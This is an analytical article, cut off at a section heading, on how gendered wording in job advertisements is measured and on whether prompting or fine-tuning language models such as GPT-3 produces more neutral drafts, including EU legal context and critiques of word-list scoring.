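# Prompting and fine-tuning language models to write gender-neutral job advertisements

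## What makes a job advertisement gendered, and what would a neutral one be?

A job advertisement is gendered when its language associates the job with men or with women. The association can be explicit, as when an advertisement asks for a man, or it can come from adjectives that few readers would notice. Employers now draft advertisements with language models, programs that produce text word by word from statistical patterns in earlier writing, and these drafts can be gendered in the same ways. Researchers have tried to reduce this by instructing the models, training them further and editing their output. Success could mean that the new wording contains fewer suspect words, changes what readers think of the job, or changes who applies, and evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the other two.

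### Requests, grammar and connotation

The plainest case is an advertisement that openly asks for a man or a woman. American newspapers once sorted their vacancies into columns headed "jobs–male" and "jobs–female". *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) describes an experiment on this practice that Bem and Bem published in 1973. Half of the women read vacancies in the two columns, as the newspaper had printed them, and half read the same vacancies in a single alphabetical list. The women who read the single list liked the male-dominated jobs better, even though both versions carried a notice that advertisers would consider either sex.

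Grammatical gender is a property of word forms and need not express a preference for one gender. English has a little of it, in titles such as "salesman" and "stewardess" and in the "he" that some writers use for an unknown candidate. German and Spanish have much more. The German word for developer, "Entwickler", is a masculine noun that many speakers use for developers of any gender, a usage linguists call the generic masculine. A German employer who wants to avoid it has to choose a gender-fair form such as "Entwickler:in".

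An advertisement can also be gendered through gender-coded wording, which names no gender but uses words that people associate with stereotypes of men or women, such as "competitive" or "supportive". Psychologists call many of these words agentic or communal. Agentic words are about assertiveness and achievement, which are stereotypically male, and communal words are about care and cooperation, which are stereotypically female. Gaucher and colleagues give paired phrasings that show how slight the difference can be. A company may write of its "dominance" in a market or of its "excellence". It may want someone to "analyze markets to determine appropriate selling prices", or it may describe the same duty as setting prices by "understanding markets".

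The boundaries of this category are less clear than the examples suggest. In *Language in job advertisements*, a study of British vacancies, Hu, Denier and colleagues scored agentic and communal trait words, but they also scored descriptions of the work ("multitasking", "pressure") and of its fit with family life ("parental leave" at one end, "long work hours" at the other). These phrases have gendered associations too, but they also describe working conditions, which don't change when an employer deletes a phrase such as "long work hours".

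### What past advertisements contain

Gaucher and colleagues compiled a list of masculine-coded and feminine-coded words from earlier research on stereotypes, then searched for them in two archives of job advertisements. Software counted the listed words in each advertisement and divided the count by the advertisement's length.

Their first sample was 493 advertisements from Canada's two leading job sites. It covered eleven occupations dominated by one gender, from plumber (1% women) to administrative assistant (97%). They left out managers because they could not confidently class those jobs as male- or female-dominated. Masculine-coded words made up 0.97% of the text in the male-dominated occupations and 0.70% in the female-dominated ones. The second sample, which was less tied to particular job titles, was 3,640 advertisements for student work placements at the University of Waterloo, grouped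 by the faculty whose students the employer wanted. Masculine-coded words made up 1.12% of the text for faculties such as engineering and computer science and 0.91% for faculties such as arts and applied health. Neither sample showed a reliable difference in feminine-coded words (0.57% against 0.67% in the first, 0.67% against 0.65% in the second).

In a 300-word advertisement, the gap is only about 0.8 words in the first study and about 0.6 in the second. Scores also varied a good deal within each group, so nobody could reliably guess an advertisement's group from its score alone. The archives show a tendency across many advertisements, and it appeared in two quite different collections.

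The reason for this difference in wording is more contested. According to social role theory, people infer the traits a job needs from the people they see doing it, which should put more masculine words in advertisements for men's fields and more feminine words in those for women's. According to social dominance theory, institutions tend to preserve the standing of the dominant group, which predicts only that masculine words will be more common in men's fields. Gaucher and colleagues took the lack of a difference in feminine words as support for social dominance theory. A null result seems weak evidence for that conclusion, particularly as the first sample tended in the direction that social role theory predicts.

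The British data are far larger and fit better with the idea that wording follows the workforce. Hu and colleagues scored 28.6 million advertisements from January 2018 to June 2023 on a scale from most masculine to most feminine, and compared the scores with the share of women in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. To separate the effect of the workforce on the wording from the reverse effect, they used workforce figures from 2001 and 2002, which advertisements written some sixteen years later cannot have affected. For each additional percentage point of women in a group, the trait words in its advertisements scored 0.283 points closer to the feminine end. Because the scale has only one dimension, this could reflect more feminine words or just fewer masculine ones, so the result does not directly contradict the Canadian null result. Explicit words such as "she" and "he" showed a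 slight opposite pattern, with groups with more women using fewer feminine ones relative to masculine ones, possibly because employers correct for the wording they can easily see.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from advertising a preference for one sex, with a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a particular sex. Sex-segregated job columns had disappeared by 1973, as Gaucher and colleagues note. The ban covers preferences that an advertisement indicates, so it does not on its face apply to an advertisement for "a competitive, dominant leader" that mentions neither sex.

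European law uses the broader term "gender-neutral". The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/970* (2023), known as the Pay Transparency Directive, is mostly about salaries, but Article 5(3) also requires employers to make job advertisements and job titles gender-neutral and to recruit without discrimination, as the law firm CMS explains. Because the duty falls on the employer, it applies whether a person or a program wrote the draft.

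A directive binds private employers only once a member state has turned it into national law, and most states missed the deadline of 7 June 2026. In September, Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) counted five of the 27 that had fully done so: Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia. Spain became the sixth on 19 November, with a decree that expressly covers both vacancy notices and job titles, according to Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026). Estonia has introduced duties on pay information for candidates but no rule on gender-neutral job titles. Finland's parliament also omitted the title rule from the package it adopted on 11 November, which the president has not yet ratified. Germany has published no bill, and Sweden's government has said it does not intend to introduce one. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas urge a mejorar la transparencia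 salarial en la UE* (2026), the European Commission had opened no proceedings against the late states by 19 November.

The directive already has some effect on employers in the late states. Mondaq's *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, a briefing for international employers, explains that public-sector employers there have been directly subject to it since 8 June 2026. It affects private employers indirectly, because courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as that law's wording allows.

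It is unclear whether "gender-neutral" applies to words like "competitive" and "supportive". The rule on job titles clearly concerns grammatical gender. A lawyer could argue that the broader rule on job notices also covers connotation, but Article 5(3) provides no list of words or test, and Deloitte reports no national law that provides either. Employers can therefore replace "salesman" with some confidence, but they have to decide for themselves which adjectives are neutral.

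### Three meanings of neutral

By one definition, a neutral advertisement contains no words from a list of gendered terms. This rule is easy to check and automate, but it is crude. It stops a nursery from using "caring" or "supportive", even though those words describe part of the work, and it allows an advertisement for a "salesman" if the list contains only trait words.

Another answer is balance, with as many masculine-coded words as feminine-coded ones. The nursery can keep "caring" if it adds something like "confident". But balance on the page can coexist with a very unbalanced occupation, and the Canadian figures happen to show this. In the female-dominated occupations, masculine-coded words made up 0.70% of the text and feminine-coded words 0.67%. On average, then, the advertisements for nurses, bookkeepers and early childhood educators were already about as balanced as anyone could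 ask, in occupations where women held between 71% and 97% of the jobs. (Who holds a job depends on far more than the advertisement, so this does not show that the wording had no effect. It does show that equal counts are no sign of equal interest.)

Neutral could also mean that the advertisement appeals equally to men and women. Most employers who worry about wording probably want this, but checking for it requires asking readers or tracking who applies, because the text alone doesn't show it. Equal appeal can also conflict with the other two meanings. In Bem and Bem's study, women showed more interest in jobs such as lineman when the advertisements openly named women as the ideal candidates than when they addressed both sexes. The advertisement that comes closest to equal appeal may therefore be one that nobody would call neutral and that the law forbids.

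It is also not safe to assume that adding feminine-coded words attracts women. When Hu and colleagues reversed their question and estimated the effect of wording on the workforce, a one-point move towards feminine trait words went with a fall of 0.26 percentage points in the share of women. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51 and the method uses the length of an advertisement to isolate the effect of its wording. That works only if length has no other connection with who holds the job, and longer advertisements may well come from different sorts of employer. Still, the estimated effect is the opposite of what a simple balancing rule would lead one to expect.

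### How a language model drafts an advertisement

An employer prompts the model to write, for example, an advertisement for a senior software engineer at a logistics firm. The model treats the prompt as the start of a text and calculates the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. If the draft has reached "We are looking for a", the model might give "motivated" a probability of 12%, "talented" 9% and "dynamic" 4%, with the rest spread over thousands of other continuations (the numbers are invented). The software then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

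With this procedure, the same prompt produces different advertisements on different runs, so a single draft is poor evidence about a model. Early words also influence later ones. For example, "driven" may become more likely once the model has written "fast-paced".

The probabilities come from training, in which a developer runs the model over a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. If the text includes past job advertisements, and those for engineers use "competitive" more often than those for nurses, then a model that predicts them accurately will reproduce the difference. The job title in the prompt is then enough to change the probabilities, even if neither the advertisements nor the prompt mentions gender.

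This argument is about what models can do, and the archives support its premise, since the wording of real advertisements follows the make-up of the workforce. It doesn't establish how strongly a given model repeats the pattern, because later training may weaken or exaggerate it. If a model copied the Canadian job sites faithfully, its advertisements for engineers and nurses would differ by less than one gendered word per advertisement. By a standard rule of thumb, a researcher would need roughly 100 drafts for each group of occupations to detect a gap of that size dependably, assuming the drafts vary about as much as the human originals did.

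Someone can intervene at four points. The easiest is the prompt, where the employer can add a neutrality instruction, a sentence that asks for unbiased or gender-neutral wording. Before any prompt arrives, a developer can fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples or rewards. During generation, constrained decoding can change the probabilities so that listed words become less likely or cannot appear. After the draft is finished, the same model or a different program can edit it in a rewrite pass.

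An employer using an ordinary chat service can only change the prompt and edit the output. Fine-tuning and constrained decoding require deeper access to the model or a provider that offers them. The methods also suit different definitions of neutrality. Blocking a list of gendered words keeps them out of the advertisement but does not show how much it appeals to men and women. A developer who cares about appeal could instead reward the model based on which candidates job-matching software pairs with the advertisement. This is closer to measuring who applies, though the software only ranks candidates and does not show whether they would apply.

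## How is gendered wording measured?

To compare a model's first draft with an edited one, a researcher has to score the wording of each. Most researchers count words from a list, but some derive scores from employers' stated preferences or compare whole sentences by meaning. Researchers have checked less often than one might expect whether these scores correspond to anything outside the text, such as what readers infer about the job.

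### The Gaucher list and the basic score

Measurement usually starts with the word list that Gaucher and colleagues applied to the Canadian archives. It has 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. More than half are stems, marked with an asterisk. The stem "compet*" matches any word that begins with those letters, including "competitive", "competitor" and "competent". An entry without an asterisk matches only the exact word, so "confident" counts as masculine but "confidence" does not.

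The research behind the Gaucher list dates from 1974 to 2004. One source was a study of long-term couples, which may be why the feminine half includes "nag", "whin*" and "flatterable", words that few employers would put in an advertisement. According to *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), a review of gendered word lists, Gaucher and colleagues sorted the words by hand into just two categories. "Active" therefore counts for as much as "aggress*". The review also covers a list that Roberts and Utych published in 2019, for which 175 online workers rated words on a seven-point scale. On that scale, 77 words count as masculine with a cut-off of 5, but only 30 score above 5.5.

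The basic score is the density behind the Canadian percentages: listed words as a share of all words, counted separately for masculine and feminine entries. Take this invented advertisement:

> We need a confident, analytical engineer to lead our pricing team. You will set challenging goals, support colleagues and report to the director.

| Word in the advertisement | Matching entry | Counts as |
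|---|---|---|
| confident | Confident | masculine |
| analytical | Analy* | masculine |
| lead | Lead* | masculine |
| challenging | Challeng* | masculine |
| support | Support* | feminine |
| the other 18 words | none | – |

The masculine density is 4/23, or 17.4%, and the feminine density is 1/23, or 4.3%. The list does not include "team" or "colleagues", though both might seem communal.

Many tools combine the two figures into one. Gender Decoder, a free website that Kat Matfield created in 2016, counts both kinds of word and reports the advertisement's overall tendency. *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements* (Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash, 2024) describes two other methods, which Tang and colleagues adapted from commercial recruitment services. In one, each feminine word cancels a masculine word, so the example would score three words masculine. The other gives more weight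 to words more specific to one gender.

A single net score loses information, because an advertisement with eight masculine and eight feminine words scores the same as one with neither. In the Canadian archives, the densities of masculine and feminine words were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.05, so advertisements with many masculine words did not tend to have fewer feminine ones.

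Gaucher and colleagues tested whether wording from the list changes what readers infer. They wrote a masculine and a feminine version of six short advertisements, and 43 students read three of each kind and estimated how many women worked in the company and in the position. The average estimate was 43% women for the masculine wording and 49% for the feminine. This is evidence that some words on the list affect how readers see a job.

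However, masculine words made up 8.4% of the test's masculine versions, almost nine times the average for real advertisements in male-dominated occupations, and those versions had no feminine words. The experiment therefore can't show whether one or two masculine words in a 300-word advertisement make any difference. It also gives no evidence about any single word on the list, because it tested the listed words together and the two versions differed in some unlisted words too ("boss" against "head", for example).

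### What a count gets wrong

Many errors come from words with more than one use. The stem "analy*" matches "analyst", so an advertisement for a data analyst gains a masculine word each time the job title appears. At the average density for male-dominated occupations, a 300-word advertisement has about three masculine words, and three mentions of the title would double that. Among the feminine stems, "child*" has the same effect in an advertisement for an early childhood educator, and "trust*" matches "NHS Trust", the type of organisation that employs many British nurses. An employer can't remove these matches without making the job harder to identify.

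The feminine stem "respon*" matches "responsive", but also "responsibilities", a standard heading in job advertisements. Yanni's poster *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads* compared human-written advertisements with ones from GPT-4. It left the heading "Responsibilities:" out of the count "to avoid distortion", but mentions doing so only for the generated advertisements. If the heading was still counted in the human-written ones, it would have added a feminine word to some of them and made the generated ones look more masculine by comparison.

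Exact entries can also produce false matches. "Kind" matches both "a kind colleague" and "this kind of work". It was among the frequent feminine words in Yanni's human-written set, but a count can't show how many of those employers wanted someone kind.

In another example, Dikshit and colleagues argue that "competitive" implies a gendered trait in "We want a competitive member to join our team" but not in "We offer competitive remuneration". This seems right about the word's meaning, but it is less clear that readers treat the two uses differently. Gaucher and colleagues' masculine advertisement for an estate agent promised "a competitive compensation package", so the second use was part of the wording that shifted the students' estimates.

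The list also misses words, including "driven" and "collaborative". It contains the misprint "implusive", so a program that copies the list exactly will never find "impulsive". The Gender Decoder version, which appears in the University of Oregon's *What is Gender Decoder for Job Ads?* (2019), corrects the misprint and adds "driven", "champion" and "fearless" to the masculine words and "collab", "share" and "inclusive" to the feminine ones.

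Other researchers have changed the list in other ways. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), a study of reference letters written by language models, uses a close variant that keeps the misprint but narrows "respon*" and "support*" to "responsiv*" and "supportiv*". This solves the problem with "responsibilities", but it also excludes "support colleagues" in the invented advertisement, so the feminine density falls from 4.3% to zero. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version of the list.

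Another problem is that density depends on the advertisement's length. Suppose the employer adds 77 words about the office, the salary and the deadline, none of them on the list. The densities fall from 17.4% and 4.3% to 4% and 1%, although all five listed words are still there. A method that makes a model write longer advertisements can therefore lower the density without removing any gendered words. Dividing by length assumes that readers notice these words less in a longer text, which may well be true.

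### Averaging several lists

Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, tried to depend less on any one list. They needed a score for an experiment on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and started with six measures. Each is a count of certain words divided by the length of the advertisement:

- masculine words from the Gaucher list
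- feminine words from the same list
- superlatives, because earlier research had found more "standout" words in recommendation letters for men
- words from a list of 2,311 that other researchers had scored for how gender-laden they are
- verbs that imply power or agency, such as "dominates"
- words with a high rating for pleasantness, emotional intensity or dominance in the NRC lexicon, a dictionary of such ratings

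To see which measures go together, Borchers and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on real British advertisements for 15 jobs. This technique finds the combinations of measures along which the advertisements differ most. The first combination, or component, accounted for 28% of the variation and the second for 18%, so more than half of the variation lay outside both. Masculine words, superlatives, gender-laden words and high-rated words all pointed in a similar direction, which Borchers and colleagues interpreted as male bias. Their composite score is the mean of those four densities:

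composite = (masculine + superlative + gender-laden + high-rated words) ÷ (4 × all words)

If a 100-word advertisement has 4 masculine words, 2 superlatives, 6 gender-laden words and 8 high-rated words, its composite is 20/400, or 0.05. The lists overlap, so one word can count several times.

"Male bias" is a loose name for some of what this score measures. A word counts if it rates highly on any one of the three NRC scales, so a very pleasant word raises the score whether or not anyone associates it with men. Borchers and colleagues also counted gender-laden words without using the words' scores, so that measure does not reflect how strongly gendered each word is.

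Borchers and colleagues left feminine words out of the formula because the position of these words on the second component was hard to interpret. That is a fair reason not to average them with the others, but the composite can therefore miss advertisements with feminine wording. If an editor replaces "confident, analytical" in the invented advertisement with "gentle, nurturing", the masculine density halves to 8.7% and the feminine density triples to 13%, yet the masculine part of the composite improves. A low composite also doesn't imply that feminine words are rare, because the masculine and feminine densities were only weakly related in the Canadian archives.

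The composite may also be unsuitable for text from a language model. When Borchers and colleagues repeated the analysis on advertisements from GPT-3, they did not find the same components. The measures correlate differently in generated advertisements than in human-written ones, so their average may not describe any single property of the generated drafts, which the researchers most wanted to score.

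Borchers and colleagues did not compare the composite with readers' impressions or with applications. They write that the gender distribution of applicants might be a more accurate measure of bias. They also acknowledge using the composite both to choose the advertisements for fine-tuning and to grade the results. A model trained this way may score well even if readers would not call its advertisements neutral.

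### Learning from employers' stated preferences

Researchers don't need a hand-made list if they have advertisements whose gender preference they already know. Some employers in India still ask openly for a man or a woman. Chaturvedi, Mahajan and Siddique (2022) used such requests in *Words Matter* to define two scores. An advertisement's "femaleness" is the probability, given its text, that the employer explicitly asks for a woman, and its "maleness" is the same probability for a man. They estimated both with multinomial logistic regression, a statistical model that turns the features of a text into a probability for each possible outcome. The model also scores advertisements with no explicit request, based on how much their text resembles that of advertisements with such a request. Their paper *Gendered language in job ads and applicant behavior* covers 157,888 advertisements, about 8%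 of which state a preference.

These scores have a firmer basis than a word list because they come from what employers actually asked for. But they may depend heavily on the occupation. Femaleness is high for beauticians, personal secretaries and school teachers, and maleness is high for cargo loaders, delivery executives and network engineers. The scores also vary between advertisements with the same job title, so they reflect more than occupation. Still, deleting the word "network" from an advertisement for a network engineer might reduce its maleness score more than any other deletion, even though the word describes the job.

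The method also needs a labour market where enough employers state a gender preference. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), which uses 332,044 advertisements from India's National Career Services portal, found explicit preferences in only about 2% of them. In the United States and the European Union, where the law forbids such requests, a researcher would have to use a model built elsewhere, and its associations might not carry over.

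### Scores that take account of context

A word count treats "competitive" the same whether it describes a person or a salary. Embeddings can be used to distinguish the two. An embedding model converts a word or sentence into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two texts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.

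The Word Embedding Association Test measures gender association by comparing how close a text's embedding is to those of a set of male words and a set of female words. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied it to job postings with two embedding models. In both, agentic wording was closer to the male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 standard deviations, which are large by the usual conventions. Embedding models learn from human writing, so this is some evidence that the association between agentic wording and men exists in the culture, but it does not test how a person reads a particular advertisement.

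Dikshit and colleagues split 6,031 academic job advertisements in science, technology, engineering and mathematics into sentences. They discarded many sentences that contained technical terms such as "Python" and used an existing model to convert the rest into numerical embeddings. In their example, "strong analytical, technical and problem-solving skills" had a similarity of 0.72 to a sentence about drive and ambition, but only 0.41 to one about mentoring students. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the sentences into three groups by similarity.

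Dikshit and colleagues used k-means, which forms groups without labelled examples, and then named the groups agentic, balanced and communal by counting Gaucher words. In the agentic group, 5.38% of the words were masculine and 1.26% feminine. In the communal group, 1.55% were masculine and 3.81% feminine, and the balanced group fell in between. Dikshit and colleagues report no accuracy, since they had no correct labels to compare the groups with. The groups' agreement with the word list can't count as evidence that the method works, because the list was used to name them.

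The groups also overlap heavily. They scored 4.03 on the Davies–Bouldin index, where lower is better. Roughly, the combined spread of a group and the group most like it is four times the distance between their centres. Dikshit and colleagues also report a Calinski–Harabasz index of 787, which they interpret as clear separation. But that index grows with the number of sentences, so the high value may partly reflect the size of the dataset, which contains 6,031 advertisements.

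To label whole advertisements, they averaged each one's sentence embeddings and ran k-means again. They also labelled the same advertisements with the word list, calling an advertisement agentic if it had more masculine than feminine words, communal if it had fewer, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

| Method | Agentic | Balanced | Communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 59.08% | 16.1% | 24.82% |
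| Embeddings | 20.94% | 79.02% | 0.04% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the rules for classifying an advertisement and has little to do with context. With the word list, one extra word is enough for an advertisement to count as agentic or communal. Averaging makes either label less likely, because agentic and communal sentences in the same advertisement partly cancel out. Without ratings from readers, we can't tell which row of the table is more accurate.

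The examples suggest that a label based on embeddings can depend on more than a single word. The method labelled one passage communal even though it opens by offering a competitive salary. But that passage also welcomes applications from women and ethnic minorities, and other sentences in the communal group mention a gender equality award and an inclusive working environment. An employer could probably make an advertisement look more communal by adding a standard equality notice, without changing how it describes the job. *Reducing Gender Bias in LinkedIn Job Ads* (Ghilain, 2025) combines word lists and embeddings in one score. This may balance out some errors, but a combined score needs checking against readers' judgements just as much.

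### Language models as judges

A researcher can also ask a language model to judge the advertisement. This is most straightforward for explicit requests, such as an advertisement that asks for a man, because an official can check the model's answer by reading the sentence. Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Discrimination in Job Vacancies*, concluded that language models could help labour authorities find explicit discrimination more efficiently, though they urge authorities to weigh alternatives that don't use AI.

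Gender-coded wording is harder to check because the answer depends on how people react to it. The closest validation comes from a study of persuasive messages, *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). Language models wrote messages under a female and a male condition, and a model acting as judge compared 300 pairs on 19 categories of language. Human annotators then answered simpler questions, such as which message sounded warmer or more caring. They picked the female-condition messages as more communal, and the male-condition messages as more agentic, significantly more often than the reverse, which matched the direction of the judge's findings.

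That is useful support for a judge's overall comparison of two sets of texts. It is weaker support for the judge's rating of a single text, since a judge and a group of annotators can agree on the average while often disagreeing about particular pairs. The words most typical of the female condition included "family", "support" and "understand", and those most typical of the male condition included "individual", "freedom" and "lead". Four of these six words match the Gaucher list, so a simple word count might have found much of the same difference without a judge.

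Noticing a tone is also different from responding to it. The annotators had to say which message sounded warmer, so they were paying attention to the language. When Gaucher and colleagues asked their students what had affected their impressions of each job, none mentioned the wording, although it had shifted their estimates of how many women worked there. A judge that agrees with attentive annotators may therefore poorly predict how the wording affects someone skimming job advertisements.

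## Do instructions or fine-tuning make a model's first draft more neutral?

In the most complete test so far, from 2022, asking GPT-3 for an unbiased advertisement barely changed the word-list score, while fine-tuning the model on 127 advertisements lowered it by 42%. However, the researchers tried only a narrow range of instructions, and they chose the 127 advertisements using the same score they later used to judge the results. Models have since become much better at following instructions, and there is little evidence on how newer ones respond to a request for neutral wording.

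### What models write when nobody mentions gender

A model's ordinary drafts could repeat the pattern of past advertisements, with more masculine words for engineers and more feminine words for nurses, or they could lean towards masculine words for every job. The choice of instruction depends on which of these happens, because asking for fewer masculine words would help with a general masculine lean but not with a nursing advertisement full of "caring" and "supportive".

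Yanni's comparison at the University of Vienna suggests a general lean in gendered wording. Yanni prompted GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and generated 836 postings, then compared them with 839 human-written postings from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Yanni used the Gaucher list to label each posting.

| Postings | Masculine-coded | Feminine-coded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
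| Human-written | 15.1% | 15.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.5% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

Masculine-coded GPT-4 postings outnumbered feminine-coded ones by nearly ten to one. This ratio counts postings rather than words. Under the usual rule, a posting with five masculine words and four feminine ones is masculine-coded, so a slight excess of masculine words in most drafts can produce a very lopsided ratio. The frequent masculine words included "analytical", "decisions" and "competitor", which could easily come from plain descriptions of office work.

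The figures for human-written advertisements are harder to believe. Yanni found 69.4% of them neutral, but when Dikshit and colleagues labelled academic advertisements with the same list, only 16.1% had equal numbers of masculine and feminine words. The frequent words on the poster suggest that word stems may not have been matched in the human-written set, which would make more advertisements look neutral. All six frequent words from that set ("active", "superior", "confident", "interpersonal", "kind" and "honest") appear in full on the Gaucher list, whereas five of the six from the GPT-4 set match only through a stem, such as "analy*" for "analytical" or "respon*" for "responsible".

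Human employers often use words like "analytical" and "responsible", so the program seems to have recognised stems in the generated postings but not in the human-written ones. The poster doesn't confirm this, and there may be another explanation. If so many of the gendered words that people wrote were missed, the comparison between the two sets is of very little use. This would not affect the lean found within the GPT-4 set.

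GPT-3 showed a bias in the same direction in the experiment by Borchers and colleagues, but a much smaller one. Real British advertisements scored 15.4% lower than GPT-3's on the study's composite measure of male bias. One of GPT-3's drafts began "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed", which gave the paper its title.

There is also some evidence that models repeat the pattern of past advertisements. *A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (2025) examined more than 600 job descriptions, half from a leading language model and half from real vacancies. The model often gave agentic qualities such as leadership to jobs that people associate with men, and communal ones such as empathy to jobs they associate with women. The published abstract doesn't name the model or give the size of the difference, so the study is evidence for the direction of the difference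 but not much more. A model could also show both patterns if it used too many masculine words in all advertisements, but especially in those for engineers.

For the newest models, most of the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave 114 LinkedIn job advertisements to GPT-5 and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each and assign a gender. It made 71% of the candidates male, including all those for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs, and made every candidate for human resources jobs female. GPT-5 evidently associates ordinary job advertisements with gender, but this task required it to choose one, which drafting an advertisement does not.

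Two other studies from 2026 had different results on how far such associations affect the text. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) examined career essays written by language models and found that a neutral prompt led to stereotypically male occupations for 67.5% of the female subjects and the same share of the male ones. Yanni's figures suggest a similar general lean, although this one is in the choice of occupation. But *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words in German résumés from several families of models and found no broad difference between male and female candidates. A model may therefore associate an occupation with men without showing it in every kind of document.

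### The experiment with GPT-3

Borchers and colleagues wanted to know which simple remedies would work for an employer without access to the inside of the model. They started with 15 jobs, chosen partly by GPT-3's own associations. They asked the model 1,000 times what gender a person in each candidate job was, and picked five jobs that it almost always called male, five that it almost always called female and five with a nearly even split:

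- male: plumber, engineer, carpenter, electrician, software developer
- female: nurse, housekeeper, occupational therapist, secretary, social worker
- even: artist, tester, administrator, project manager, writer

For comparison, they collected 1,275 real advertisements, 85 for each job, from a popular British job site in January 2022. They then wrote nine plain prompts, such as "Write a job ad for a plumber", and nine that mentioned neutrality or diversity. GPT-3 completed each prompt 40 times for each job, so each set of nine produced 5,400 drafts.

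The researchers also fine-tuned three versions of the model on real advertisements. Each training example pairs a request with a finished advertisement, and training makes the model more likely to produce that advertisement's words in response to the request. One version trained on 1,163 advertisements for all 15 jobs, another on the 127 with the lowest composite scores, and the third on the 125 with the highest. They chose the two small sets from the bottom and top tenths within each job title. This was a sensible precaution, because the low-scoring set might otherwise have contained more advertisements for nurses and fewer for engineers.

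The table shows how each group's composite score differs from that of GPT-3 with plain prompts. A negative number means less of what the researchers call male bias. The last two columns show realism, or how hard it is to tell a draft from a human-written advertisement.

| Advertisements | Change in score | Realism, classifier | Realism, human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, plain prompts | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
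| GPT-3, neutrality and diversity prompts | −1.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Real advertisements | −15.4% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on all advertisements | −17.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on the 127 lowest-scoring | −41.8% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on the 125 highest-scoring | +9.0% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The classifier was a simple statistical program that estimated the probability that an advertisement was real. As a check, three people judged a sample of 30 advertisements from each group, and the table gives the share that the majority thought were written by humans. No share of 30 advertisements rounds to 0.95, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. The judges were unanimous in 86% of cases. They recognised almost every draft from the unmodified model as synthetic, whatever the prompt, but thought all the drafts from the low-scoring version were written by humans.

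Fine-tuning clearly made GPT-3's drafts look like real advertisements. Thirty out of thirty is a small sample, so the true rate could well be nearer 90%, but even the gap between 3% and 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

The researchers also combined the two methods by adding the neutrality and diversity prompts to a fine-tuned model, but this made both the score and the realism worse. They mention this only in a footnote and don't explain it. Perhaps the extra sentence made the request look less like the ones in the training examples, so the model went back to writing as it did before fine-tuning.

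### Why the prompts did so little

Borchers and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the prompts helped on average. Their main table shows a fall of 1.3%, but in the text they describe the drafts as "marginally worse" than those from the plain prompts. The scores for individual prompts confirm the table. The nine plain prompts average 0.0591 and the nine others 0.0583, which is the same 1.3% fall.

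The average hides a good deal of variation, however. These are some of the individual scores, each based on about 600 drafts:

| What the prompt asked for or mentioned | Composite score |
|---|---|
| an advertisement "without any gender bias" | 0.063 |
| a "gender neutral" advertisement | 0.062 |
| *average of the nine plain prompts* | *0.059* |
| equal appeal to men and women | 0.059 |
| a firm committed to diversity | 0.057 |
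| a firm focused on diversity in hiring | 0.054 |
| a firm focused on hiring minority groups | 0.046 |

Asking for a gender-neutral advertisement probably had no effect on the score. Drafts written with the request scored slightly higher than drafts written without it, but trivial changes to the plain prompts, such as replacing "write" with "generate", varied the score from 0.057 to 0.061. In a draft of average length, a difference of 0.001 is about a third of one match with the word lists.

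The prompt about minority groups scored 22% below the plain average and accounts for all of the overall improvement. The other eight prompts average 1.3% above the plain ones. Of all nine prompts, the five that asked for a neutral or equally appealing text scored about 4% above the plain average, while the four that described the employer scored about 7% below it. Nobody planned this comparison in advance and there are only nine prompts, so it is a hint at most.

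Describing the employer might work better because GPT-3 produced likely continuations, and an advertisement from a firm that cares about diversity probably reads differently from the average one. "Gender neutral" is a less helpful cue because people mainly use the phrase for pronouns and job titles, so a model could follow the instruction by avoiding "he" and "salesman" while keeping words like "competitive" and "analytical".

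But the lower score may have little to do with how the draft described the job. GPT-3, when asked to write for a firm focused on minority groups, produced an advertisement for an artist that included the sentence "If you are an artist of color, please apply!" A sentence like this lowers the density of listed words because most of its words are not on the lists, and because it takes up space the model might otherwise have used to praise the ideal candidate. An employer would hardly call that draft more neutral, since it openly addresses one group of applicants, which the prompt hadn't asked for.

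The plain prompts also gave GPT-3 very little information. The researchers deliberately left out the details of the job to see what the model wrote unaided. A model given only the word "plumber" has to invent the rest of the advertisement, and general praise of the candidate is the easiest material to invent. A real employer would usually supply the duties, hours and salary. These details alone would probably make the draft less gendered, since they would leave less room for words like "dynamic" and "confident", but the experiment didn't test this.

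### What went wrong in the drafts

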